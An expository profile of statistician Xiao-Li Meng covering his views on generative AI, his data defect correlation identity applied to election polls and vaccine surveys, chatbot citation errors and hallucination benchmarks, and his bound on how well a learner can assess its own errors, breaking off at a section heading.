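# Xiao-Li Meng on statistics, uncertainty and trustworthy AI

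## Who is Xiao-Li Meng, and what is his view of generative AI?

Xiao-Li Meng is a professor of statistics at Harvard University and the founding editor-in-chief of the open access journal *Harvard Data Science Review*. Since 2023 he has written and spoken often about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, code or other content. He uses these systems and expects a good deal from them. He also thinks people can trust them only if they know where the underlying data came from, how defective those data are and how large the errors may be.

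### Career and outlets

Meng studied mathematics at Fudan University in Shanghai and earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1990 under the statistician Donald Rubin, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Curriculum Vitae of Xiao-Li Meng* (2025). He taught at the University of Chicago for ten years and returned to Harvard in 2001. He chaired its statistics department from 2004 to 2012, then served as dean of the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences until 2017. He was president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics in 2018–19.

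Much of Meng's research concerns missing data. In multiple imputation, one of his subjects, a statistician fills each gap in a dataset several times with different plausible values, analyses every completed version, and uses the disagreement among the results to estimate how much uncertainty the gaps add. His profile by the Harvard Department of Statistics also lists work on what he calls uncongeniality, the problem that arises when the person who prepares the data and the person who analyses them make assumptions that do not match. Anyone who trains a model on text that strangers have collected and filtered is in much the same position as the analyst. His other main field is statistical computing, including Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that approximate a complicated probability distribution by drawing a long chain of random values from it.

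Meng makes his public argument about AI in three outlets. The first is *Harvard Data Science Review*, which he founded and which MIT Press publishes for the Harvard Data Science Initiative. It went online on 2 July 2019, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Harvard Data Science Review Launches* (2019). The department's profile lists him as its editor from 2018 to the present, and the host of the Harvard Data Science Review Podcast's *Active Industrial Learning* (2026) introduced him in July as editor-in-chief. The second outlet is that podcast, which he co-hosts. In an October episode of the Harvard Data Science Review Podcast (2026), he and Liberty Vittert Capito questioned two polling specialists about how much a poll's margin of error leaves out. The third is the XL-Files, his column in the IMS Bulletin, the magazine of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. The column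 is full of puns and references to wine, and he first wrote at length about ChatGPT there. The September issue of the IMS Bulletin (2026) still lists him as a contributing editor.

### Data science as an "artificial ecosystem"

Meng opened the journal's first issue with an editorial called *Data Science: An Artificial Ecosystem*. He explained the title that December in an interview with Kevin Guthrie, president of the education nonprofit ITHAKA (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2020). He chose "artificial" because people made data science and it depends heavily on computers, as AI does, and "ecosystem" because its fields change one another. Statisticians had spent a century lending their methods to agriculture, genetics and economics without feeling endangered, but he said that a field that fails to evolve with its surroundings will now go extinct.

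Several readers asked why Meng did not call data science transdisciplinary. He answered in a second editorial, *Five Immersive 3D Surroundings of Data Science* (2019), using a distinction from his co-editor Robert Lue. Specialists in a transdisciplinary project pool their perspectives on a problem but change little themselves, while species in an ecosystem evolve through contact. Meng then lists five surroundings, each a set of three. One set is academia, government and industry, and another is the humanities, the social sciences and the natural sciences with engineering. The last set, philosophical, analytical and practical, is the most relevant to AI, because he argues there that training in analysis alone is becoming "inadequate, and indeed dangerous". Most real problems have no optimal solution that anyone can compute. They require compromises that no algorithm can settle, such as the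 one between the usefulness of data and the privacy of the people in them.

Meng told Guthrie that a university should no more have a department of data science than a "Department of Science", and he praised the University of California, Berkeley, for creating a university-wide division. This view also explains his choice of authors and guests, who have included philosophers, legal scholars and historians as well as engineers.

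When Guthrie asked what disturbed him most about data science, Meng answered, "Selection, selection, selection." Researchers select data, methods and results, and journals select the striking findings. A probability is a count of what happened divided by a count of what could have happened, and unreported selection changes the second number without anyone noticing. With enough selections, an analyst can reach almost any answer. Meng said the problem is old, but machines now do the selecting out of sight and on a massive scale. In social science and policy, the damage may take years to show, "and by then it's too late". He said this three years before ChatGPT, and he raises both the scale and the delay again when he discusses it.

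### The statistical vocabulary

Meng's warnings rest on a few statistical ideas, which one example can illustrate. Suppose exactly 40% of the adults in a city hold a library card, and a polling firm telephones people during working hours to estimate that percentage.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the result that a method gives on average. If the firm repeated its poll many times and the results averaged 43%, the bias would be 3 percentage points. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average: with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from that average) of 2 points, the variance is 2 squared, or 4. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the results and the truth, and it combines the other two:

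mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here the total is 9 + 4 = 13, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 3.6 points. More phone calls would shrink the 4, but the 9 would stay the same as long as the firm kept calling when many people are at work.

In a simple random sample, every group of a given size has the same chance of selection, as when the firm draws 1,000 names by lottery from a complete register of adults and all of them reply. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 samples, on average. If 400 of the 1,000 people hold a card, the 95% interval for the share of all adults who hold one runs from about 37% to 43%.

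Uncertainty quantification is the wider practice of giving a justified number for how far an estimate or prediction may be from the truth. A forecaster does this well if it rains on about seven in ten of the days when she gave a 70% chance of rain. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who collected them and what the collectors did to them before analysis. For the telephone poll, it would include the times of the calls and the number of people who hung up.

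The last two ideas depend on each other. The usual formula for a confidence interval accounts for variance but not bias, so the telephone poll could report a narrow range that is off by 3 points, and only the data's provenance would give a reader reason to doubt it. Meng's measure of data quality, the data defect correlation, addresses this hidden bias.

### Hopes and fears in the 2023 columns

Meng first tried ChatGPT on 25 February 2023, when he gave it the chore of devising a fundraising strategy for his journal. In the XL-Files for April/May 2023, he reports that it immediately returned eight steps. None were new to him, but he knew of no human strategist who could have matched the speed. He concluded that the technology will take over some human jobs and do them better, much as calculators turned abacuses into collectors' items. He no longer doubted that this would happen, but he was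 unsure how far it would go.

A second trial impressed him more. He had written that a birthday poem by ChatGPT came "from an artificial heart", and he asked the chatbot whether his English was correct. It fixed a verb and then, unasked, remarked on how well the phrase suited a heartfelt poem by an artificial intelligence. Meng says that the machine understood the pun for all practical purposes, though he does not claim that it understood him in any deep sense. What matters most, he says, is his feeling that a machine had engaged him emotionally.

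In the same column, Meng writes that almost everyone is "in the deep dark when it comes to the science behind ChatGPT", and that without that knowledge nobody can be sure such a feat of engineering will not inflict "a societal massive stroke". He calls this unlikely, as a stroke is for most people. Sensible people still exercise and eat well, because a stroke is grave and hard to undo, and because good habits lower the odds with modest effort. He argues that society should likewise keep up a "collective and enduring mental exercise" about AI before anything goes wrong.

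Meng's stroke analogy makes a reasonable case for precaution, but it is weaker at one point than he allows. Doctors know from the records of very many patients how often strokes occur and which habits prevent them, while no comparable record exists for societies that have adopted chatbots. His "unlikely" is therefore a judgment unsupported by any number, though he usually asks others for one. He also doesn't say what the social stroke would be.

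In his second column of 2023, Meng compares banning a technology to telling a teenager not to watch an R-rated film. He argues that once the public has taken an interest in a technology, the only way to suppress it is to offer a better one, so people should study its benefits and dangers and steer it. He appeals to history but cites no cases. He followed his own advice that summer by joining a reading group on generative AI that his colleague Lucas Janson had started, and he and a doctoral student, Ritwik Bhaduri, surveyed what the tools could do.

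One use they picked out was sentiment analysis, in which a model labels news headlines as positive, negative or neutral, here to predict the next day's stock market. Meng thought it very likely that AI would replace many of the people who do such labelling. He distinguishes the collective wisdom of humanity from the intellect of any one person, and does not go as far as saying that AI surpasses human intelligence. A chatbot gives a person nearly constant access to a digitised version of that collective wisdom, "however incomplete or biased". It also produces in moments a synthesis that thirty experts in a room might never agree on, though he grants that it can lack the depth of differing human views.

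Meng expected the number of academic articles to surge and could only hope that their quality would hold. When he asked chatbots for a list of his own papers, they invented some and misattributed others. He feared that unchecked inventions would enter the training data of later systems and seem true through repetition. He saw this as a reason for closer scrutiny rather than "cause for panic", and thought humanity might grow wiser if enough people made scrutiny a habit. He concluded that the primary goal of AI is "not to supplant, but to amplify human intelligence".

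That later remark is consistent with the abacus passage in his first column only if the passage is a forecast about particular jobs and the remark is about what AI should be for. If the remark were a prediction about what AI will do to every worker, it would contradict the column.

### From "Future Shock" to 2026

The journal's main response to ChatGPT was a 2024 special issue, *Future Shock: Grappling With the Generative AI Revolution*. The title comes from Alvin Toffler's 1970 book about the disorientation people feel when change arrives too fast. The computer scientist Francine Berman, the AI researcher Ralf Herbrich and the ethicist David Leslie edited the issue, and Leslie and Meng (2024) wrote the editorial in *Future Shock*. The editors had already joined Meng for a public webinar on 14 December 2023. Meng and Berman (2024) wrote in the notice for the *Future Shock* video that the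 panel would ask whether generative AI was exposing society to future shock, whether its pace was putting unsustainable pressure on the norms of research and teaching, and how regulators and the public could respond. The Harvard Data Science Review Podcast made the recording into an episode, *Future Shock* (2024), with Meng as host. Queen Mary University of London held the launch of the issue's policy forum in June 2024.

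Meng left open whether generative AI amounts to a future shock. The University of Minnesota's abstract for *Future Shock*, a talk he gave there in May 2024, says this is still debated and lists narrower questions for the audience: whether the technology is intelligent to some degree, how to keep data confidential, and what "individual privacy" means once such systems exist.

By 2025 he was writing more about what AI means for his own field. *Statistics and AI* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which Meng co-wrote, describes a March 2024 webinar for about 1,000 statisticians in which he took part. In his June/July 2025 XL-Files column, *If Statistics Must Die... Let It Go Out with All Its Styles*, he argues that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own) use statistical prediction and reasoning and could never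 replace them. He expects statistics to last as a discipline as long as humans do, but thinks it might not last as a profession. He had also made the point about the profession in his spring 2025 editorial for the journal, and it is the starting point for his advice to statisticians.

Meng's fullest recent statement on the dangers of AI is an interview with Xun Chen, head of data and statistical sciences at the drug company AbbVie. It first ran in a newsletter in the summer of 2025 and was republished as Chen (2026), in *Statistician 2.0*. In it, Meng gives engineers generous credit and admits that statisticians would probably never have come up with large language models. He is relaxed about black boxes, systems whose inner workings the user does not understand. People drive cars without knowing how the engine works, but they know enough not to put petrol in the wrong place. He worries about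 scale and speed. Someone who misuses a household appliance loses some money or suffers a minor injury, and learns from it. With powerful AI, he says, "we often don't get a second chance", because mistakes can happen instantly, on a massive scale and beyond repair. He wants safety habits like those of a chemistry laboratory, where the rules look excessive on most days but exist to guard against rare catastrophes. He also wants developers to build tools for detecting, auditing and safeguarding alongside their AI systems, as a country with missiles builds missile defences.

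This goes further than the stroke comparison of 2023, where the problem was that nobody understood the science. Here Meng treats ignorance alone as tolerable, and the danger is that errors will happen too fast for anyone to learn from them. He made a similar point about selection to Guthrie in 2019, though the damage from bad policy research came too slowly for people to notice in time, while the damage from AI may come too fast.

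Meng gave his most recent major address on AI in June 2026, at the banquet of the International Chinese Statistical Association's symposium, whose theme was responsible innovation and trustworthy decisions with AI. ICSA announced the talk under the lighthearted title *An AI—Absolutely Intoxicating—Journey from Vine to Mind* (2026), and ICSA (2026) called it "rousing".

### Where he stands on AI takeover

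Some AI researchers warn of a takeover, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue their own aims and humans permanently lose control. Meng takes no position on that possibility in the 2023 columns or the interview with Chen. He does not discuss whether an AI system might seek power or deceive its makers, and he gives no probability of human extinction. The "societal massive stroke" is too vague to count as a prediction of takeover or extinction.

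Like those researchers, he thinks that an improbable disaster deserves preparation if nobody could reverse it, and that people are deploying systems they do not understand. But the dangers he describes are mistakes and misuse: a false reference that nobody checks, a biased dataset that everybody trusts, an error that spreads before anyone can stop it. A well-behaved AI system with no aims of its own could cause all of these. When he expressed scepticism about bans in 2023, he was writing about people who wanted to forbid the use of ChatGPT. He did not address proposals to halt or slow the training of more powerful models, so his scepticism does not place him in the takeover debate either.

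## Why does he trust a small random sample over a huge dataset?

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains how a small sample can describe a whole country by comparing it to tasting soup. If a cook stirs well, she can judge the saltiness of a saucepan or a vat from one spoonful. Drawing names by lottery has much the same effect as stirring. In *Big Data Soup*, an episode of the podcast Stats + Stories, he adds that a nurse takes about the same amount of blood from a large patient as from a small one, because blood is well mixed.

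The 2018 paper began with a question from Jeremy Wu of the US Census Bureau, who asked Meng's department which is more trustworthy, a random sample of 5% of a population or a dataset of unknown quality that covers 80% of it. Meng has since asked many audiences the same question. Most statisticians choose the 5% sample, but some waver when the 80% becomes 95% or 99%. There must be some percentage at which they would switch, and Meng wanted a formula for it.

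### The 2018 identity

Suppose an analyst wants the average of some quantity in a population of N people and has data on n of them. The share of the population in the data is f = n/N. Meng's formula for the error is

error of the sample mean = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured across the population. Meng calls it the difficulty of the problem. If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and one respondent is enough. The middle term depends on the amount of data and falls to zero when the data cover everybody.

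The term ρ is the data defect correlation, Meng's measure of data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between the quantity of interest and whether a person is in the dataset (1 if present, 0 if absent). A positive ρ means that people with high values are more likely to be in the data, so the dataset's average is too high. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known exposure, so the share of positive tests overstated the share of infected people.

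The proof starts from the sample mean, which equals the population average of mark times quantity, divided by f. Subtracting the true mean leaves the covariance between mark and quantity, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the marks is √(f(1−f)), which becomes √((1−f)/f) when divided by f. No step depends on how the data were collected, so the formula is exact for any dataset whose recorded values are true.

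In the library card example, 40% of adults hold a card, so σ is about 0.49. If a poll reaches a tenth of the city, the middle term is 3. A correlation of only 0.02 would then raise the estimate to 43%.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review that uses the identity, calls quality the only one of the three components an analyst controls. Meng acknowledges that more data also reduce the error and that extra information can make a problem easier, but he thinks quality matters most and is the hardest to assess.

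### Why the size of the population matters

The standard error of a simple random sample of n people is very nearly σ × √((1−f)/n). Dividing Meng's error by it cancels σ and (1−f), and because n/f is just N, the result is

error ÷ standard error of a random sample of the same size ≈ ρ × √N

In a random sample, ρ is rarely exactly zero, but its typical size is about 1/√N. This cancels the √N factor in the error, so pollsters can usually ignore the size of the country. When people choose whether to take part, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows, so the error relative to a random sample's grows with √N. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations.

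The law concerns the ratio of a survey's error to the error of a random sample of the same size. With the same f and ρ, a survey of a country of 200 million people is off by as many percentage points as a survey of a town of 20,000. But the country's survey is 10,000 times larger, and a random sample that large would be 100 times more accurate than one the size of the town's survey, so the ratio is 100 times higher for the country.

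Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would do equally well on average:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1−f) × ρ²)

If a dataset covers half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, a correlation of 0.05 reduces its effective size to 400.

An analyst who ignores ρ will not notice the loss. As n grows, the usual confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A small biased sample is less dangerous because its interval is wide. About half of nominal 95% intervals still contain the truth when the bias is twice the standard error, but almost none do when it is five times the standard error.

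Meng also uses the formula to answer Wu's question. For the US electorate, the 80% dataset beats a perfect 5% random sample only if its correlation is below about 0.0006. Because real surveys are not perfect, he then compares a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. The big dataset is better unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If refusals have made the survey's correlation five times that of a true random sample, the big dataset is still better at correlations up to 0.0068. He found none that large in his election data, so he would trust the big dataset. At 50% coverage the limit falls to 0.0034, and he would no longer be confident. His preference for the small sample therefore depends on how random it is and how much of the population the large one leaves out.

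### The 2016 election

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the media sometimes reported about 50 polls in a day. Meng guessed that the late polls together had reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Nobody combined them into one dataset, but as a thought experiment he asked how useful such a dataset would have been.

He estimated ρ from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, using the respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. Once the election results were in, he could solve the identity for ρ in each state. The values for Clinton's supporters centred on zero, while those for Trump's were almost all negative and centred near −0.005, meaning that Trump's supporters were less likely to report their choice.

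In a close race σ is about 0.5, and with f = 0.01 the middle term is √99, or 9.95. The error is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about −2.5 percentage points, so a tied race would look like 47.5% for Trump. That error is about 76 times the standard error of a random sample of 2.3 million, which is about 0.03 points. The effective sample size is 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.005²), or about 400, which is 99.98% smaller than 2.3 million.

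A correlation of 0.005 is larger than it looks here, because in a 1% sample of an evenly divided electorate, ρ cannot exceed about 0.1 in either direction. Meng's figures imply that at −0.005, 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Trump's supporters were thus about 10% less likely to respond, and most people would expect that to spoil a poll.

The weakest part of this estimate is the correlation, which is borrowed from the election study. That study had 35,829 confirmed voters, less than 0.03% of the turnout. In a sample that small, a correlation of −0.005 implies a much wider gap in willingness to respond than it does in a 1% sample, so there is no strong reason to expect the same value in the pooled polls. The figure of 400 is best read as an illustration. When Meng tries a response gap ten times smaller, the effective sample size rises to 40,000, which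 is still a loss of 98%.

The pattern across states is better evidence. If one group is reluctant everywhere, the relative error should grow with the square root of the number of voters, which gives a slope of 0.5 on a logarithmic plot. Meng found a slope of 0.44 for Trump's share, with a standard error of 0.09. For Clinton's share it was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.16, which is consistent with no growth. The 95% intervals for Trump's share contained the actual result only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, and only barely. Clinton's did so in 26 of 51 places, so an average correlation near zero did not make the survey accurate in each state. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that in 2024, too, states with bigger samples had bigger errors for Trump's share.

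### The vaccine surveys of 2021

An election lets researchers check surveys against an official result only once, but the US vaccination campaign gave them an official count to check against for months. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, a 2021 Nature article by Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, compared three online surveys of American adults with the count of first doses from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

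| Survey | Typical size | Source of respondents | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Households with an email address or mobile number on file | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for those who lack them | 4.2 points |

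The ranking holds even if the CDC's count was off by 5% in either direction. The Axios–Ipsos 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook intervals missed it and were too narrow to see on the paper's graph. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size for the national vaccination rate was below 10.

The surveys overestimated vaccination partly because of who answered them. Adults with no more than a high school education made up 39% of the population but 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its designers had weighted the answers by age and gender. These adults were also less likely to have had a vaccine. Education doesn't fully explain the error, though, because the Census Bureau weighted its survey for education and race and still overestimated by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and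 gender, to imitate Facebook's method. It overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time. They conclude that careful recruitment matters at least as much as weighting.

Surveys in India showed a similar pattern. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares the Indian arm of the Facebook survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses, to a survey of about 2,700 people. The average error was 37% for the large survey and 14% for the small one. But smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium US surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the benchmark too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from official vaccination rates, with a median error of 9.8 points.

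### The reply from the Facebook survey's designers

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) responded to an earlier draft of the Nature article, which had put the effective sample size at 20. They helped run the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University. They accept that the survey overstated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy. But they had designed it to spot local outbreaks quickly, which takes tens of thousands of answers a day and is possible even with a biased sample, as long as the bias changes slowly.

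They also asked how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. In simulations, it needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst day, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. A sample of 20 people cannot rank 50 states. This objection is valid, and Meng had conceded the principle in 2018, when he wrote that data quality depends on the purpose of the analysis. The final Nature article also reports that the survey's ranking of states moved much closer to the official one, with the rank correlation rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

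The designers are less convincing about vaccination trends. The survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 points in May, so it exaggerated the speed of the campaign. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that its estimates and the official figures rose together in every state, with rank correlations mostly above 0.8. But a cumulative count of vaccinated people can only rise, so any survey with steadily rising estimates would correlate strongly with it. Their evidence on infections is stronger, because infections go up and down. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone ill locally closely tracked the states' reported case rates.

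Another objection is that a rise in the correlation ρ does not prove that a survey is getting worse. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a population in two equal halves, one of which is half as likely as the other to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer a survey. As vaccines become available, ρ rises although nobody's willingness to answer has changed. Bradley and colleagues also say that a rising ρ is not proof of a worsening survey.

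False answers can also increase the measured data defect. If an intimidating interviewer makes everyone claim to be vaccinated, the formula gives a large defect even for a perfect random sample. The Axios–Ipsos survey also worded its question differently, asking whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offering "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the options. Its designers speculate that this made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. The Nature article acknowledges that its figure includes such errors and is therefore not strictly a correlation between answering and being vaccinated. The study shows convincingly that the two big surveys gave worse national estimates, but it cannot determine exactly how much of the error came from who responded and how much from what they said.

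### Using the correlation without knowing the truth

Everyone in a dataset has the mark 1, so an analyst can't calculate the correlation ρ from the dataset alone. Calculating it requires knowing the true average, which would make the estimate unnecessary. Meng instead borrows ρ from similar cases in which the truth came out later. He wrote that if the 2020 election resembled that of 2016, the error for Trump's share might, at worst, reach 18 times the random-sampling standard error in California and 6 times in Oklahoma. The method works only if people are as reluctant to answer as they were last time, and nobody can confirm that in advance.

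Analysts usually try to correct for this by weighting, which counts the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily and can lower ρ. Meng extends the identity to weighted averages and shows that uneven weights also add error. The ideal weights depend on each person's chance of entering the dataset, which is unknown for most data that weren't deliberately sampled. He sees no prospect of weighting lowering ρ to the level of a random sample when the population is large. But that standard is very demanding, and an estimate can be useful without meeting it. By his formula, cutting ρ by a fifth raises the effective sample size by more than half.

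The identity is also limited to averages, including percentages and anything else that can be written as an average. Meng calls the right measure of data defect for a population's maximum or minimum an open problem, and he treats predictions about individuals as a separate and harder question. Neither the 2018 paper nor his later commentary on data quality calculates ρ for the text used to train a language model. Anyone calculating it would first have to decide what population the text should represent and which average to estimate.

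### Data minding and data confession

An analyst cannot detect a dataset's bias from its numbers alone and has to investigate their origins. On Stats + Stories, Meng advised asking where the data came from, who collected them and for what original purpose. Meng (2021), in *Enhancing (publications on) data quality*, calls this inspection "data minding", a pun on data mining. It should come before the analysis and cover how people conceived, collected, processed and curated the data. He describes data as "a human product, not a natural product", with all the insights and oversights of the people who made them.

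He tried this on eight articles in a special issue of a statistics journal. One looked for changes in global terrorism over time. For the years up to 1997, its database included events that "came to the attention of the compilers", and Meng asks what that meant in practice and whether the compilers' training or backgrounds changed. One of the few shifts the article detected fell in January 1998, when the database's rules for inclusion changed. Without a record of the rule change, a reader might have mistaken the shift for a change in terrorism.

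Another article used daily deaths in Montreal to set a threshold for heat warnings. It did not say whether "daily" meant the day of death or the day of the report. Because a heat wave usually lasts less than a week, a reporting delay of a few days could blur the link between heat and deaths. A third article counted pedestrians by the Wi-Fi signals of their phones. Meng carries two phones at home but leaves one in the hotel when he travels, so he doubts that a single correction would suit both business and tourist districts.

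Blocker and Meng (2013), in *The potential and perils of preprocessing*, argue that choices made while preparing collected data constrain every later analysis and usually cannot be undone. Suppose a laboratory measures each sample five times and stores only the average. An analyst cannot later recover the five readings to find out how noisy the instrument was, however sophisticated the method. Blocker and Meng therefore treat collection, preparation and analysis as one collaborative job, even when strangers do the different parts.

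Data minding is possible only if the people who handled the data describe what went wrong. Meng calls such a disclosure a data confession and makes one himself. He had estimated how many pages each of the eight articles spent on every stage of the work, to show that they gave most of their space to methods and results. He admits that he guessed many of the counts, that page sizes differed and that he counted some passages twice, so readers can judge whether these faults matter to his conclusion.

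Meng worries less about "garbage in, garbage out" than about "garbage in, package out", because people usually discard garbage if they recognise it. He adds that calls for transparent algorithms should extend to transparent data, which he considers at least as important. He admits that authors who disclose flaws in their data invite criticism and extra work, and may undermine their own findings. He points to medicine, where disclosing side effects is normal. But drug companies disclose them largely because regulators insist, and Meng asks journals only to find ways to encourage authors to disclose.

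## How well can a learning system judge its own errors?

In March 2023 Meng asked ChatGPT for some representative articles by Xiao-Li Meng, so he could check the answers himself. All four it listed were fictional. He repeated the request on 20 August with two versions of the underlying model. GPT-3.5 listed five articles, and four were real. The fifth was a supposed 1990 paper with Alan Gelfand, who has never written with Meng, and the page numbers given for it spanned two unrelated articles in the journal. GPT-4, generally the stronger model, listed six articles and gave the wrong authors for four. In two of these, it replaced a co-author with another of Meng's colleagues. In another, it credited Meng and his doctoral adviser, Donald Rubin, with an article comparing software packages, which two other statisticians had written years later.

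Meng thought the software paper was an especially revealing mistake. The word "software" appears in one title on Rubin's long list of publications and in none of Meng's, so anyone who had read both lists would doubt that the two had written such a paper. But a model trained on existing text gets little practice at noticing what is absent, a skill Meng called "negation learning". He also pointed out that a false reference is easy to check, but that people often use chatbots to explore unfamiliar fields, where a plausible title raises no suspicion. Made-up references that nobody checks could then become training data for later models.

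These tests are now dated. They produced 15 references about one person, which is enough to show that the fault existed but not how common it was. Meng also did not test his explanation.

### How often models guess in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing company, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. It consists of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The company calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

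hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two Google models did far better. Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

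A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. The benchmark also reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, and its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. The rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless.

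The figures have improved quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without a loss of accuracy. These comparisons over time are rough, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Hallucination rates from different sources are even harder to compare. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% the same day. Both figures are so far below 51% that OpenAI and Artificial Analysis cannot have been measuring the same thing.

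Google's low rates show that developers can build a model that usually holds back when it lacks an answer. They do not settle whether Meng's diagnosis was right, since a model might hold back without having learned anything about what is absent from its training data. Either way, a model that declines at the right moments must have some internal estimate of its own error. Meng took up the question of how good such an estimate can be, for statistical learning in general, in a paper dedicated to the statistician C. R. Rao. The paper is Meng (2025), *A Heisenberg-esque Uncertainty Principle for Simultaneous (Machine) Learning and Error Assessment?*

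### What cross-validation estimates

Meng was responding to a discovery about cross-validation, the most common way to estimate how well a model will predict new cases. Suppose an analyst has data on 100 house sales and wants to predict prices from features such as floor area and age. She divides the sales into ten groups, fits a model to nine of them and measures its errors on the tenth. She repeats this until each group has been the test group once, then averages the errors. She then fits a final model to all 100 sales and usually treats the average as that model's error on future houses.

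Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that this is a misreading in one standard case. Prices in that case depend linearly on the features, with normally distributed noise of constant size, and the analyst fits the model by least squares. For any given set of features, the cross-validation figure is then statistically independent of the final model's true error. If a second dataset had the same houses but fresh noise in the prices, cross-validation on it would be just as good a guide to the first model's error as cross-validation on the first dataset.

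The proof uses the classical result that least-squares coefficients and residuals are independent when the noise is normal with constant variance. Residuals are the gaps between the observed and fitted prices. The final model's true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, and the cross-validation figure depends only on the residuals.

Cross-validation estimates the average error of the models that the same method would produce from many datasets of the same size. This average is useful for choosing between two methods, but someone about to release a particular model would rather know that model's own error. The difference between the two is negligible when observations greatly outnumber coefficients, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge, but it matters when a model has many coefficients for the data available.

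Bates and colleagues found a more serious practical problem with the confidence intervals that analysts attach to cross-validation. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times wider. Cross-validation uses each observation for both training and testing, so the measured errors are correlated and the usual formula understates their variability. The researchers devised a nested form of cross-validation that brings the miss rate close to the intended one in many examples. An analyst can therefore still put a reliable range around a model's error, even when her estimate does not track that error.

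### The bound

Meng introduces his result with a joke he heard from the comedian Jay Leno around the time of the 2000 census. Leno asked why the Census Bureau, if it knew what percentage of people it had missed, didn't just add them back. The bureau had estimated the undercount from outside sources, such as administrative records and a follow-up survey. Without outside data, though, Leno's question is close to a proof of Meng's result. Anyone who could predict the error of an estimate could subtract the prediction and get a better estimate. So if an estimate can't be improved, its error can't be predicted from the same data.

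To say how much an imperfect estimate leaves to predict, Meng compares its mean squared error with the lowest that any unbiased method could achieve:

relative regret = (error of this method − lowest achievable error) ÷ error of this method

He then considers an error assessor, any quantity calculated from the same data as a guess at the actual error, including whether the estimate is too high or too low. His theorem is

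(correlation between assessor and actual error)² ≤ relative regret

The short proof starts by subtracting a multiple of the assessor from the estimate. The best multiple reduces the mean squared error to (1 − correlation²) times its original value. This reduced error cannot fall below the lowest achievable error, and rearranging that condition gives the bound. An optimal method has no regret, so the correlation must be zero. Statisticians have long known this special case, and Meng adds a measure of the trade-off for methods that fall short of the optimum. He calls the inequality "low-hanging fruit" for a more general theory.

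*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the requirement that a procedure for estimating a mathematical quantity from incomplete arguments "should not be able to predict its own errors". Meng derives the same unpredictability as a consequence of learning well.

### An example with 100 weighings

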